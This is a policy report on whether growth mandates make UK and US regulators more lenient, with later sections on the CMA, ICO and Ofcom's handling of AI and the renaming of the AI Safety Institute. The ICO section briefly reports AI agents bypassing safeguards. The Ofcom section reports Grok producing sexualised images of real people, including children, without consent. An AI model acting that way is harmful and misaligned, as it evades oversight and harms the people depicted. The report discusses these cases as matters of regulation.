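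Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal supervision, but Agarwal and colleagues found no change in the growth of their lending. This is some evidence that strict supervision need not come at the expense of growth. However, the banks were mostly small, and a year or so under one supervisor may be too short for lending to respond.

States whose supervisors were lenient compared with federal supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government rescue money. A weak local economy could produce both lenient supervision and failing banks, so the comparison between states doesn't show that leniency caused these outcomes. The 2013 draft has a somewhat stronger result for individual banks, which were more likely to fail later if their state ratings had been much more favorable than their federal ones.

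In their first draft, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the leniency to capture. The published version instead links it to the different weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for self-interest, including the "revolving door", in which officials go easy on firms that might later employ them. In the 2013 draft, local unemployment had the largest effect of the factors they tested. State supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks are most likely to be in trouble.

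An innovation mandate asks an overseer to care more about the economy, and the state supervisors already did. As far as the study can tell, they were honest, yet they gave the same banks better ratings than federal supervisors did. This is good evidence that incentives and loyalties affect oversight even when the rules are identical. It is much weaker evidence about written mandates, because the study did not compare supervisors who had a growth duty with supervisors who lacked one, and the state and federal agencies also differed in budgets, staff and political masters. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a legislature added competitiveness to the federal supervisors' duties or removed it from the state supervisors' duties.

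### What else explains the crisis

Most explanations of the 2008 failures have little to do with mandates. The strongest is that banks had too little capital to absorb their losses, and that the rules allowed this. The FSA found no evidence that RBS had breached its minimum requirement. Under the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS's best-quality capital would have been about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. The new rules require at least 4.5%, and 9.5% for the largest banks in normal times. Central banks and regulators from across the world had agreed the old rules, so a British mandate can hardly explain them.

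Supervisors also trusted the wrong models. Banks estimated their possible losses from past price movements, often over only the previous 12 months. *The Turner Review* points out that these calculations showed low risk in the spring of 2007, when the system was close to failing. The International Monetary Fund had written a year earlier that spreading credit risk among many investors had made banks more resilient. FSA board members largely shared that belief, which would have given them a reason to leave banks alone even without an innovation mandate.

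Small supervision teams are a less convincing explanation for Britain's bank failures. One US regulator kept more than 30 examiners on site at a bank the size of Citibank, and others sent staff too, but Turner concluded that this approach had been no more successful than Britain's at preventing failures. Canada had few supervisors per bank and came through the crisis relatively well. US supervisors had no competitiveness duty like the FSA's, yet they also failed, which also weakens the case for blaming the mandate.

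These causes may still be partly connected to the mandate. Liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its bills when lenders lose confidence, is the best place to look for a connection, because there was no international standard and the FSA could have acted alone. The FSA acknowledged in 2003 that its liquidity rules were deficient, but it shelved the reform in April 2004, partly because capital reform had priority. By August 2008 RBS had less than a third of the liquidity cover that later rules would require.

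Competitiveness is not the recorded reason for that decision, but the FSA thought it "almost certain" that tougher proposals before the summer of 2007 would have drawn complaints that they would damage London. The mandate probably did not cause the original mistake. It more plausibly helped make the mistake harder to correct by giving critics of stricter rules a legal principle to cite, though this is a judgment about what would have happened, since nobody made such a proposal.

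### From banks to AI models

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is perhaps the closest parallel for the AI testing institutes. Countrywide could leave a regulator that asked difficult questions, and an AI developer can likewise decline to share its next model with an institute that does so. The developer's position is stronger in one respect, because a bank must have some regulator, while a developer under a voluntary scheme can go without a tester.

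The state supervisors' record also suggests that officials who believe their country's prosperity depends on AI may give developers the benefit of the doubt without being told to. The FSA had a broad remit, and its board spent its time on familiar complaints while a larger danger built up. An AI regulator could do the same if it concentrates on fraud and offensive content and neglects severe failures that have no precedent.

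Other lessons carry over badly to AI because finance is much easier to study. Bank losses are measured in money. RBS alone recorded £32.5 billion of losses on its loans between 2007 and 2010, and anyone can compare that with the cost of supervision. The harms from a model that helps someone plan an attack, gives a teenager dangerous advice or deceives its users have no such common unit, so if an institute becomes less thorough, the effect won't appear on a balance sheet.

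There is also less data for AI. *Inconsistent Regulators* used 15 years of examinations, a single five-point scale and a timetable that sent different supervisors to the same banks. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they replace those models quickly. To repeat the study for AI, two institutes would have to take turns evaluating the same developers' models on one agreed scale. Even then, they would need years to collect enough cases.

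The third difference is legal powers. American bank supervisors receive financial reports from every bank each quarter. They can remove a bank's senior managers, end its deposit insurance or order it to stop a practice. If such a supervisor becomes lenient, the change can show up as orders it did not issue. The British and American testing institutes cannot issue orders, so a researcher would have to look for leniency in their choice of tests, the wording of their reports and the problems they raise with developers in private. The FSA's record is a better guide to the EU's AI Office than to these institutes, because the Office has legal powers of its own.

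In 2007, banks and their supervisors mistook a dangerous financial system for a safe one, even though they had decades of data on prices and defaults to learn from. An AI institute that finds nothing alarming in a new model has far less experience to help it judge whether it ran the right tests.

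## The legal duty on UK regulators to promote growth

The FCA and PRA have their own growth objective. Many other UK regulators have a weaker obligation, the growth duty in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires them to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they use their regulatory powers. Ofcom and the ICO have this duty, but the CMA does not.

Section 108 also requires regulators to consider how important it is for growth that they act only when needed and that any action they take is proportionate. A regulator that asks whether an order is necessary, and whether a cheaper one would work as well, already does much of what the section requires.

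### Which regulators have the duty

Ministers list the regulators and functions the duty covers in a separate order, not in the Act itself. The first order took effect in March 2017. *Growth Duty* (2024), the UK government's statutory guidance for regulators, explains that these functions include setting requirements and standards, giving guidance and enforcing the rules. The duty doesn't apply to local councils, or to regulators carrying out devolved functions in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. A regulator must consider growth when deciding whether to refer a case to a prosecutor, but not when conducting a prosecution or a civil case.

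In May 2024 ministers extended the duty to Ofcom, the energy regulator Ofgem and the water regulator Ofwat. All three can enforce competition law in their own industries alongside the CMA, but the growth duty does not apply when they do. It also does not apply to Ofcom's functions under Part 3 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which deals with mergers. Ofcom's work on online safety is not exempt, and the guidance mentions online safety as an example of a protective duty that a regulator may have to balance against growth.

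*Regulating for growth* (2026), a study by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, lists the ICO among the regulators with the duty and the CMA among those without it. The growth duty therefore does not apply to competition law, whichever body enforces it. Some other cases are less clear. The business department gave the auditors a list of 62 regulators that it thought had the duty. Ten of them replied that they did not, and one no longer existed. The department accepted two of the ten objections but still disagreed with the other eight regulators, more than eight years after the duty took effect.

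### What it requires in a decision

Under the guidance, regulators should consider growth over the medium to long term and across the whole economy, not only in their own sector. This could favour some AI rules that developers dislike. For example, a safety requirement might cost chatbot companies money but give many other firms the confidence to buy chatbots. The guidance also suggests signs that a regulator is supporting innovation, such as regulating the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. A regulator following this advice would prefer to regulate how a bank uses an AI model rather than the model itself.

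The guidance says the growth duty does not excuse a regulator from its other duties, and its purpose is not to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections". Companies that break the rules also harm competitors that follow them, so the guidance says regulators should deal with offenders. A regulator may decide that protection outweighs growth in a particular case. It may also depart from the guidance, but it should record why.

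According to the UK government, the duty still allows a regulator to choose an option that is better for innovation or trade, even one it would otherwise have ruled out. The regulator will have the most freedom to do this when its protective duties allow several options. For example, if two ways of checking a product protect the public equally well, the regulator has a legal reason to choose the cheaper one.

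If a company challenged a regulator's decision in court, the judge would probably follow Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment (1995), a planning case. The House of Lords held that officials who consider everything relevant may give one factor little or no weight, provided their decision is not irrational. Even if the company proved that the regulator had ignored growth, the decision might stand, because the Senior Courts Act 1981 generally stops judges from overturning a decision if considering growth would very likely have led to much the same outcome. A consumer group could also sue if a regulator let growth override one of its protective duties.

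### The ICO's extra duty

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO a principal objective for its data protection work, which is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use that data. The ICO must also have regard to several secondary matters where it thinks them relevant. These include the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the need to fight crime and protect public and national security, and the fact that children may be less aware of risks.

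Suppose a company has trained a customer-service model on its customers' private messages, and the ICO is considering ordering it to stop. The ICO first considers what level of protection is appropriate. It then considers whether the order would hold back innovation or competition. The separate growth duty also requires it to consider the wider economy. If the messages reveal health problems and the customers had no warning, the ICO can make the order and record that privacy mattered more. If removing names from the messages would prevent most of the harm, innovation and growth are both reasons to order that instead.

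The ranking is less strict than it looks, because the principal objective itself refers to the interests of the organisations that control personal data, as well as those of the people the data describes and the general public. The objective requires appropriate protection, which may be less than the greatest possible protection. The ICO can therefore consider a company's commercial needs when deciding how much protection people should have, before it reaches the duty on innovation. But the new duty is easier to set aside than the growth duty, because the ICO may decide that innovation is irrelevant to a case, whereas section 108 has no such exception.

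The 2025 Act also requires the ICO to prepare a strategy for meeting its new duties and the growth duty together. The strategy could affect the ICO's work more than any one duty does in a single case, because it influences which complaints the ICO investigates and where it assigns staff.

### Plans for a stronger duty

The Treasury's Regulation Action Plan of March 2025 put more direct pressure on regulators without changing section 108. In it, the government promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25% by the end of the Parliament and to make regulators less averse to risk. The plan included 60 pledges from 17 regulators, including the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, although the National Audit Office found that about half of the pledges predated the plan. Ministers also began reviewing these regulators' performance twice a year, and the government started to publish how well the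 regulators met targets for handling applications.

In October 2025 the UK government announced that it would strengthen the duty. Its press release, *Business Secretary sets out new stronger duty for regulators*, promised to make growth "a guiding principle for regulators". It also announced independent reviews of key regulators and a public dashboard where businesses could comment on their performance. The government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Update and Next Steps* cited a survey in which 47% of businesses called regulation an obstacle to their success in 2024, up from 45% in 2022.

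Keir Starmer's government then announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. The government said in *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) that the Bill would give a list of leading regulators a clear mandate to prioritise growth "without undermining their important core functions". Ministers would gain a statutory power to issue steers defining what growth means for different regulators, and regulators would have to report on their use of the duty. The Bill's other main measure is a power to relax existing rules temporarily in regulatory sandboxes.

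Ministers have described the planned duty in several ways. In October 2025 they wanted regulators to "consider and promote growth", as quoted in *HMT Regulation Action Plan* by techUK, the technology trade association. The May notes referred to prioritising growth. By July, the plan was for regulators to "actively support" growth alongside their core responsibilities, according to the UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026).

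These phrases could have different legal effects. A regulator can meet a duty to consider growth without taking any action, but the same inaction might breach a duty to actively support growth, so companies would have more grounds to challenge regulators in court. Ministers also say that regulators must continue to put their core duties first. If the final wording reflects both promises, the new duty will probably resemble the secondary objective that financial regulators already have.

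The Bill's prospects became less certain when Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister. The House of Lords Library thought it unclear how far the new government would pursue its predecessor's plans. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed in September that the Bill would create the sandbox powers, but the UK government's announcement, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, did not mention the growth duty. On 25 November, Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the Bill as "proposed". Regulators therefore still work under the 2015 wording.

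It is also uncertain whether a stronger duty would apply to the regulators that deal with AI. The May notes name Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive as examples. Ofcom and the ICO would be natural additions because they are under the existing duty, but Parliament could apply the new one to fewer regulators.

*Fair Rules, Fair Growth*, by the Fairness Foundation and the campaign group Unchecked, proposes replacing the growth duty with a "Fair Growth Duty" that would also promote opportunity, better health, safer streets and net zero emissions. This might stop regulators from treating growth as whatever companies ask for. But it would give each regulator several more goals to balance, and research on agencies with many missions suggests that outsiders would find it harder to judge their work.

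In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) doubts the government's approach for other reasons. Carr, who spent three years developing an earlier, broader Regulators Bill, expects one of the new Bill's two main measures to do more harm than good and calls the other "probably necessary but not sufficient". On this view, a stronger growth duty would be insufficient at best.

The duty may also be aimed at the wrong people. Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue in *Taming Leviathan* that regulatory costs grow because governments face constant pressure to regulate, while businesses, consumers and public services bear the costs. They want the government to measure the full cost of its rules and stop the total from rising. A growth duty on regulators can't do that, because regulators have to enforce laws that ministers and Parliament write. When the National Audit Office asked regulators what stopped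 them from doing more for growth, their top two answers were legislation and resources.

### What regulators did with the duty

Nobody knows whether the growth duty has produced any growth. The National Audit Office found that the business department did not monitor how regulators responded to the duty between 2017 and 2023. Ministers have been able to require annual reports from regulators since 2016 but have never done so. When the department introduced a voluntary form in 2024, only 18 of 60 regulators completed it. Regulators with the duty or named in the Action Plan appeared before parliamentary select committees 1,084 times between 2013 and 2025, and only four of those hearings mentioned the growth duty.

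The auditors therefore ran their own survey in July and August 2025. Of the 56 regulators that responded, 40 said they had done something differently because of the duty. The auditors asked those 40 what they had changed and allowed several answers.

| Reported change | Share of the 40 regulators | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board meetings | 60% | 24 |
| Changed governance arrangements | 38% | 15 |
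| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% | 14 |
| Started a new activity | 35% | 14 |
| Introduced training | 35% | 14 |
| Reported publicly on the duty | 33% | 13 |
| Set up a new team | 15% | 6 |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% | 5 |
| Stopped an activity | 8% | 3 |

About five regulators, or 9% of those that responded, said the duty had changed their regulatory decisions. This is the best available evidence that the duty is too weak to matter much. Most regulators talked about growth or altered their procedures, as one would expect from a duty to consider growth.

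The low figure doesn't settle whether the duty affects decisions. If a regulator gives slightly more weight to growth, only its borderline decisions should change, and it may not notice the difference. Officials can also drop a strict proposal before anyone writes it down, in which case there is no decision to change. About 14 regulators said they had changed their decision-making criteria or internal reporting, and new criteria should eventually change some decisions.

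The answers were also self-reported, and the auditors did not check whether the changes were effective. Regulators under pressure to support growth have a reason to report plenty of activity, but they may be reluctant to admit that growth affected a ruling on safety or privacy. The survey took place a few months after the Action Plan, so some regulators may have credited the duty with changes they made to satisfy ministers.

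### Culture, targets and ministers

Regulators told the National Audit Office that the duty had contributed to a culture in which growth was more prominent and staff felt able to make decisions that favoured it. Just over half of the 40 regulators that had made changes said having the duty in law was helpful. Ofgem said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission, but did not claim that it was the main reason.

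The ICO's example is smaller and easier to assess. In 2024 it launched an online tool that writes privacy notices, which explain how organisations use personal data. Businesses used it to produce about 6,000 notices by March 2025, and the ICO estimates that the tool saved them £2.93 million in 2024–25. The tool helps firms obey the law without relaxing it. If all work to promote growth were like this, it would reduce protection mainly by taking up staff time.

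Targets could have more effect than the duty, because officials can miss them. The UK government's *Regulators Growth Goals 26 27* asks the Civil Aviation Authority for an approach to drones that "maximises the likelihood of approvals". The authority could raise the approval rate harmlessly if it explained its requirements better and operators submitted safer plans. But a manager could also raise it by accepting weaker plans, and the rate alone would not show which had happened. An equivalent goal for AI would create the same problem.

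Ministers have been less clear about the risks they want regulators to take. In the National Audit Office's example, if the FCA relaxes its rules on what mortgage borrowers can afford, more people will be able to buy a home, but more will probably lose one. The Action Plan asked regulators to be less cautious, yet the departments in charge had not asked other departments to state how much risk they would accept. The Public Accounts Committee's *Regulating for growth* (June 2026) found that regulators still lacked adequate guidance on acceptable risk, and that the Treasury and the business department had not clearly defined the growth they wanted. The two departments also had no "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

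The lack of guidance could make regulators either more or less cautious. A regulator that expects to be blamed for an accident has good reason to carry on as before. But if its leaders worry more about the next ministerial review, they may guess what the minister wants and relax the rules. The minister then gets a more lenient regulator without having to defend the extra harm in public. For example, if ministers want the ICO to let companies train AI models on more personal data, they should say how many more privacy breaches they would tolerate.

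The CMA, which has no growth duty, provides a rough test of whether pressure works without one. It is one of the Action Plan's leading regulators and has received a steer from ministers. According to the UK government, whose ministers wanted the changes, by May 2026 the CMA had spent 18 months changing how it works to make its decisions faster and more predictable. Quicker decisions may also be good for consumers as well as companies. Even so, the CMA's changes were at least as visible as those that most regulators attribute to the growth duty.

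This suggests that pressure from ministers matters more than section 108, though nobody has compared regulators' decisions closely enough to be sure. The pressure has grown since the auditors' survey. The government has revived the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit that pushes departments and regulators to cut costs for business. It reports to a group of senior ministers, and its chair attended Cabinet in November 2026, according to Business Quarter. In September the government also said that the Chancellor would bring key regulators together before the next Spending Review to look for ways they were holding businesses back.

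If Parliament passes the Bill as ministers have described it, this pressure will have a firmer legal basis. A regulator could still put protection first, but it would have to report on its support for growth, and a minister could define what growth means.

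## UK government steers to the CMA, ICO and Ofcom on AI

On 24 December 2024, then prime minMinister Keir Starmer, Chancellor Rachel Reeves and Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds wrote to 17 UK regulators, including the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom. The letters, which had no legal force, asked each regulator for five reforms that would support growth over the coming year, with answers due by mid-January. The ministers wanted regulation that "does not unduly hold back investment", according to City AM's *Starmer demands ‘concrete proposals’ on growth from regulators*.

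Several regulators met to discuss their proposed replies, according to UKRN's *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), a letter to ministers from a network of 18 regulators. On 16 January Reeves met chief executives at the Treasury, who told her they had to balance growth with their other legal responsibilities. She offered to hear where those responsibilities got in the way, but she also wanted more ambition and a change of culture, away from "excessively focusing on risk", according to the UK government's *Chancellor calls on watchdog bosses to tear down regulatory barriers*.

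### What the three regulators promised

Bokkerink and Cardell (2025), the CMA's chair and chief executive, had replied three days before that meeting. *Response to correspondence from government* called the CMA "fully supportive" of the drive for growth and offered five actions. One was to implement the new digital markets regime, in force since 1 January 2025. It allows the CMA to give a very large technology firm "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for its conduct. AI was a small part of the letter. The CMA would encourage competition among the companies that supply AI and its components, and would use AI to detect bid-rigging in public contracts.

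Most of this was in a draft annual plan, in which the law firm Willkie found the word "growth" more than 100 times. The CMA published the draft the same day and had already been discussing it with government departments, so the December letter can't have caused much of what the CMA offered, although earlier political pressure may have. That autumn Starmer had singled out the CMA for holding back growth, and in November the CMA said it would concentrate on "truly problematic mergers", according to Daily Sabah's *UK ousts chair of antitrust body for failing to back growth agenda* (2025).

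In ICO (2025), the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, promised a single set of rules for developers and users of AI products, and said he would support legislation to turn the rules into a statutory code. He also proposed an "experimentation regime", in which businesses could test new ideas under the ICO's supervision while temporarily exempt from specific data protection requirements. He told ministers that firms "from Meta to Microsoft" were already launching products in Britain before the EU because British regulation was more predictable and pragmatic.

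Ofcom promised the least on AI. Dawes and Grade (2025), its chief executive and chair, wrote mainly about fibre networks, radio spectrum and broadcasting. On AI, they mainly pointed to a pilot advice service for innovators that Ofcom already ran with the CMA, the ICO and the FCA. They also offered online tools to explain the rules to small firms covered by the Online Safety Act 2023. They reminded ministers that Ofcom had long had a "bias against intervention" and a willingness to act promptly when necessary.

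The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January, while the regulators were finishing their replies. The plan called for departments to include safe AI innovation in their strategic guidance to regulators, and for regulators to publish a yearly account of how they had enabled AI-driven growth. It also recommended an experimentation regime like the one Edwards offered three days later. That offer is the clearest case of a regulator adopting an idea from ministers' AI policy, though the ICO could not exempt anyone from the law until Parliament changed it.

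### A new chair and a written steer

Bokkerink left on 21 January, eight days after the CMA's supportive reply. The UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) announced that it had accepted his resignation and appointed Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's business in China and then in Britain, as interim chair. Reeves told an audience at Davos that Bokkerink had made way for somebody who "does share the mission and the strategic direction" of the government. Retail Week reported that Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests".

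Tom Smith, a competition lawyer and former legal director at the CMA, told reporters that now was the time to file a merger. But an executive at a large British technology and media company said Bokkerink had been leading the CMA's work on growth. If so, ministers removed a chair who was already doing much of what they had asked. Other regulators' leaders could reasonably conclude that a supportive letter would not protect their jobs.

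Four months later the UK government published its formal instructions in the *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025). The steer applies wherever the CMA has discretion. Under the steer, the CMA should give "appropriate consideration" to prioritising actions that favour growth and investment when it chooses which investigations to open and which remedies to impose. It should also use the digital markets regime "flexibly, proportionately and collaboratively" and support the government in delivering the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The CMA has to report each year on how it has applied the steer. Ministers also wrote that the CMA must exercise its legal functions independently at all times.

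The government says the CMA should consider what authorities in other countries are doing and avoid duplicating their work where it effectively deals with a problem in the UK. This may be the most important instruction for AI, although it does not mention AI. Most of the largest AI companies are American, and authorities in Brussels and Washington investigate them too, so the CMA has an official reason to wait for a foreign authority to act. Waiting could save money and spare companies from conflicting orders. But a foreign authority has no duty to protect British customers, and it may settle for a remedy that applies only in its own jurisdiction.

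### AI partnerships and large technology firms

Between 2023 and 2025 the CMA examined five partnerships between big technology companies and AI developers, and blocked none of them. Three were Microsoft's, with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and the others were Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The CMA had closed four of the cases before ministers sent their December letter, mostly because the deals did not meet the legal test for a merger. It closed the Microsoft–OpenAI case in March 2025, six weeks after Bokkerink left, having decided that Microsoft influenced OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

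The European Commission had already concluded in 2024 that the same partnership did not fall under its merger rules. Together with the CMA's four earlier decisions, this suggests that the outcome was due to merger law, even though the timing looks suspicious. Merger law was not written for partnerships in which a company invests and supplies computing power without taking control. The CMA might have read the law more broadly, but it was not doing so before the change of chair either.

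The digital markets regime is a better test, because the CMA has more choice about how to use it. The January 2025 draft plan already included first investigations under the regime, and the CMA went ahead with them under Gurr. The first three covered Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Google and Apple. The CMA was gentler on remedies. In February 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee that questioned Gurr about his permanent appointment, complained that the CMA had sought "non-binding, frankly legally meaningless commitments" from Apple and Google on mobile platforms, and that it had delayed action on Google's treatment of news publishers by about a year (Business and Trade Committee, *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026).

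A few months later, in June 2026, the CMA acted on the publishers' complaint by ordering Google to credit sources better in its AI search results and to let publishers opt out, according to an Indian Express headline on NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news*. The CMA could have cited the steer and waited for the European Commission, which had opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025.

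In September the CMA also strengthened a plan to make Google offer people a choice of search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome. Qualifying AI assistants could appear among the options (Business Quarter, *CMA widens Google search choice proposals*, 2026), but rivals such as ChatGPT would have no guarantee of a place (Koopman, *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*, 2026). This enforcement also promotes innovation because Google's challengers gain from it. The think tank IPPR makes a similar argument in *Bottleneck Britain*, which warns that AI will benefit the whole British economy only if a handful of companies do not keep the gains.

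The steer probably influenced the CMA's choice of voluntary commitments over binding rules on mobile platforms, since ministers had asked for collaboration and proportionality. But the CMA had already promised a "participative" process with "no surprises" in its January letter. It also had other reasons to economise, as Byrne noted that a budgeting error was forcing it to cut its staff by 10%. The merger figures are even harder to interpret, because they are so small that a single case can make a year look lenient or ordinary. Gurr told the committee that the CMA had blocked one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one in January 2026.

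### Consumer law and AI agents

The CMA became more active in consumer protection while the steer was in force. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that since April 2026 the CMA had opened six consumer cases, against firms ranging from Ryanair to Microsoft, and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. Little of this was due to the steer. A 2024 Act made the fines possible by allowing the CMA to enforce consumer law directly from April 2025, without first going to court.

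The CMA has preferred to negotiate over AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta told the CMA several weeks in advance that it planned to launch Muse, a personal agent, in the UK. The CMA (2026) pressed Meta to respect customers' legal rights, and Meta made its terms and conditions fairer before the launch on 24 November. The CMA says it is still talking to Meta, will watch how Muse works in practice and will act if it has concerns.

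Ministers asked the CMA to work this way, and customers got better terms on the first day. A formal investigation would probably have taken months and begun after people had already signed up. But outsiders can't tell what the CMA asked for and did not get, and it has not published the original terms alongside the new ones. If Muse harms its users, the CMA will also be investigating a product whose launch it helped to prepare.

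### The ICO's unfinished rules

The ICO has not yet delivered the AI rules it promised in January 2025. In November 2026, its report on AI in online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". *UK Report November 2026* (2026), from the specialist publisher Privacy Laws & Business, was still covering what to expect from the code. Edwards had offered the rules as a way to give businesses certainty, so the delay of nearly two years is a failure to promote innovation as much as to protect the public. Companies that want to train models on personal data still lack clear rules, as do the people whose data they would use.

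While the rules were pending, the ICO relied on persuasion. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The companies agreed to explain more clearly how they use personal information in training and to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. The ICO will check that they keep their promises. It accepts that some problems remain unsolved, including how to remove a person's details from a model already trained on them.

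The ICO also contacted several developers after reports that AI agents had bypassed safeguards, and asked for evidence on how organisations control agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

The growth agenda may not explain the ICO's preference for promises over penalties. In his January 2025 letter, Edwards boasted that companies launched products in Britain before the EU, a difference that already existed. He had an interest in flattering his office, and EU competition rules may account for some of the companies' delays. Even so, his letter suggests that the ICO was relatively accommodating before ministers asked it to be. Their December request may have had more effect on the ICO's willingness to advertise this approach than on its decision to adopt it.

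### Ofcom, chatbots and Grok

Ofcom's powers over AI depend on how a service works. The Online Safety Act applies to an AI-generated image that a user posts on a social network just as it applies to a photograph. Ofcom explained this to online services in an open letter in November 2024, before ministers asked for growth proposals. The Act also covers a chatbot if it lets users interact with each other, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. In early 2026, the Act did not cover a chatbot that did none of these things, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. A companion app that encouraged a teenager to self-harm in a private conversation could therefore be outside Ofcom's powers. Parliament left this gap in the 2023 Act, so it can be explained without the growth steer.

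Ofcom moved quickly when it had the power to act. In early January 2026 reports emerged that people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, one of the first by any regulator in the world, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In February and March its researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

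The results have been slower. In October Ofcom reported that Grok still generated sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented. It also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X then changed its systems to block them, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law. Some of the delay is because the Act requires Ofcom to issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before making a final one.

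The ICO and regulators abroad opened parallel investigations, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. It is unclear how far the ICO's case has progressed.

The Grok case is the best evidence against the view that the growth agenda has stopped British regulators from confronting AI companies. Ofcom was among the first to act, against a powerful American company and during a government campaign for lighter regulation. But the case was easy in one respect, because ministers had no wish to defend sexualised images of children, and CMS describes political pressure on Ofcom to finish quickly. Ofcom has not yet faced a harder public test, such as a product that ministers want Britain to adopt, with less visible harms and victims who don't know they have been harmed.

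Ofcom has also continued to tighten its rules for online services. In September it gave companies only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading (Ofcom, 2026).

### Democratic priorities or lost independence

Gurr made the fullest case for steering at his hearing. He argued that independent experts should decide individual cases, such as whether to block a merger, because companies and consumers can then trust that decisions rest on evidence. But in a democracy, he said, the elected government should decide how much weight to give growth and consumer protection. Without a steer, a regulator would have to set its own priorities, and voters could not hold it to account for them. He added that ministers had not interfered in any individual decision during his year as interim chair.

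He also denied that the steer made growth the CMA's overriding goal. He wanted as much business investment as possible, subject to "absolute constraints" against harming competition or consumers. On the earlier scale of mandates, he was treating the steer as a secondary objective. Ministers called growth the "overriding national priority" in the steer, so his reading is cautious, and a different chair could read it less cautiously.

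Critics worry that a regulator can lose its independence even if the laws protecting it stay in force. No Act changed when Bokkerink left, but his successor, Gurr, and everyone else at the CMA knew why he had gone. They don't need instructions about a particular case to know which cases would annoy the government. Byrne told Gurr that Bokkerink had been "effectively removed" and asked him how robustly he would stand up to ministers.

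The democratic argument supports the written steer well, because ministers published it, MPs can question it, and the CMA has to report on how it applied it. It is a poor justification for the change of chair. Bokkerink had endorsed the growth mission in writing, and the steer that might have given him a standard to meet did not appear until four months after he left. If ministers want to set priorities openly, they should publish them before judging a regulator's leaders against them.

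Gurr became permanent chair on 27 February 2026 for a five-year term. By then the government was consulting on a plan to extend the steer's influence. Independent panels currently make the final decisions in the CMA's in-depth merger and market investigations, and Gurr complained that "literally no line" connected the steer to their decisions. The government proposed replacing the panels with a system more like the one for digital markets, in which expert committees decide cases within a framework set by the CMA's board. The CMA supported the vast majority of the proposed reforms. If they go ahead, the chair, whom ministers appoint, will lead the board that sets the framework for these decisions too.

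## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Ministers needed only an announcement to redirect the AI Safety Institute, whereas they had used a letter, a new chair and a formal steer to redirect the CMA. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. He dropped some of its subjects and added others, but said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change".

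Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute in November 2023, at the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that Sunak had launched earlier that year. Its founding paper gave it the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced models, carry out safety research and share what it learned with governments, companies and academics.

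### What Kyle dropped, added and kept

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's announcements, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept |
| Help with cyberattacks | Included | Kept |
| Loss of human control over AI | Included | Kept, as a possible future risk |
| Bias and discrimination | Included, among harms to society | Dropped |
| Persuasion and effects on democracy | Included | Not listed |
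| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Ruled out |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team |

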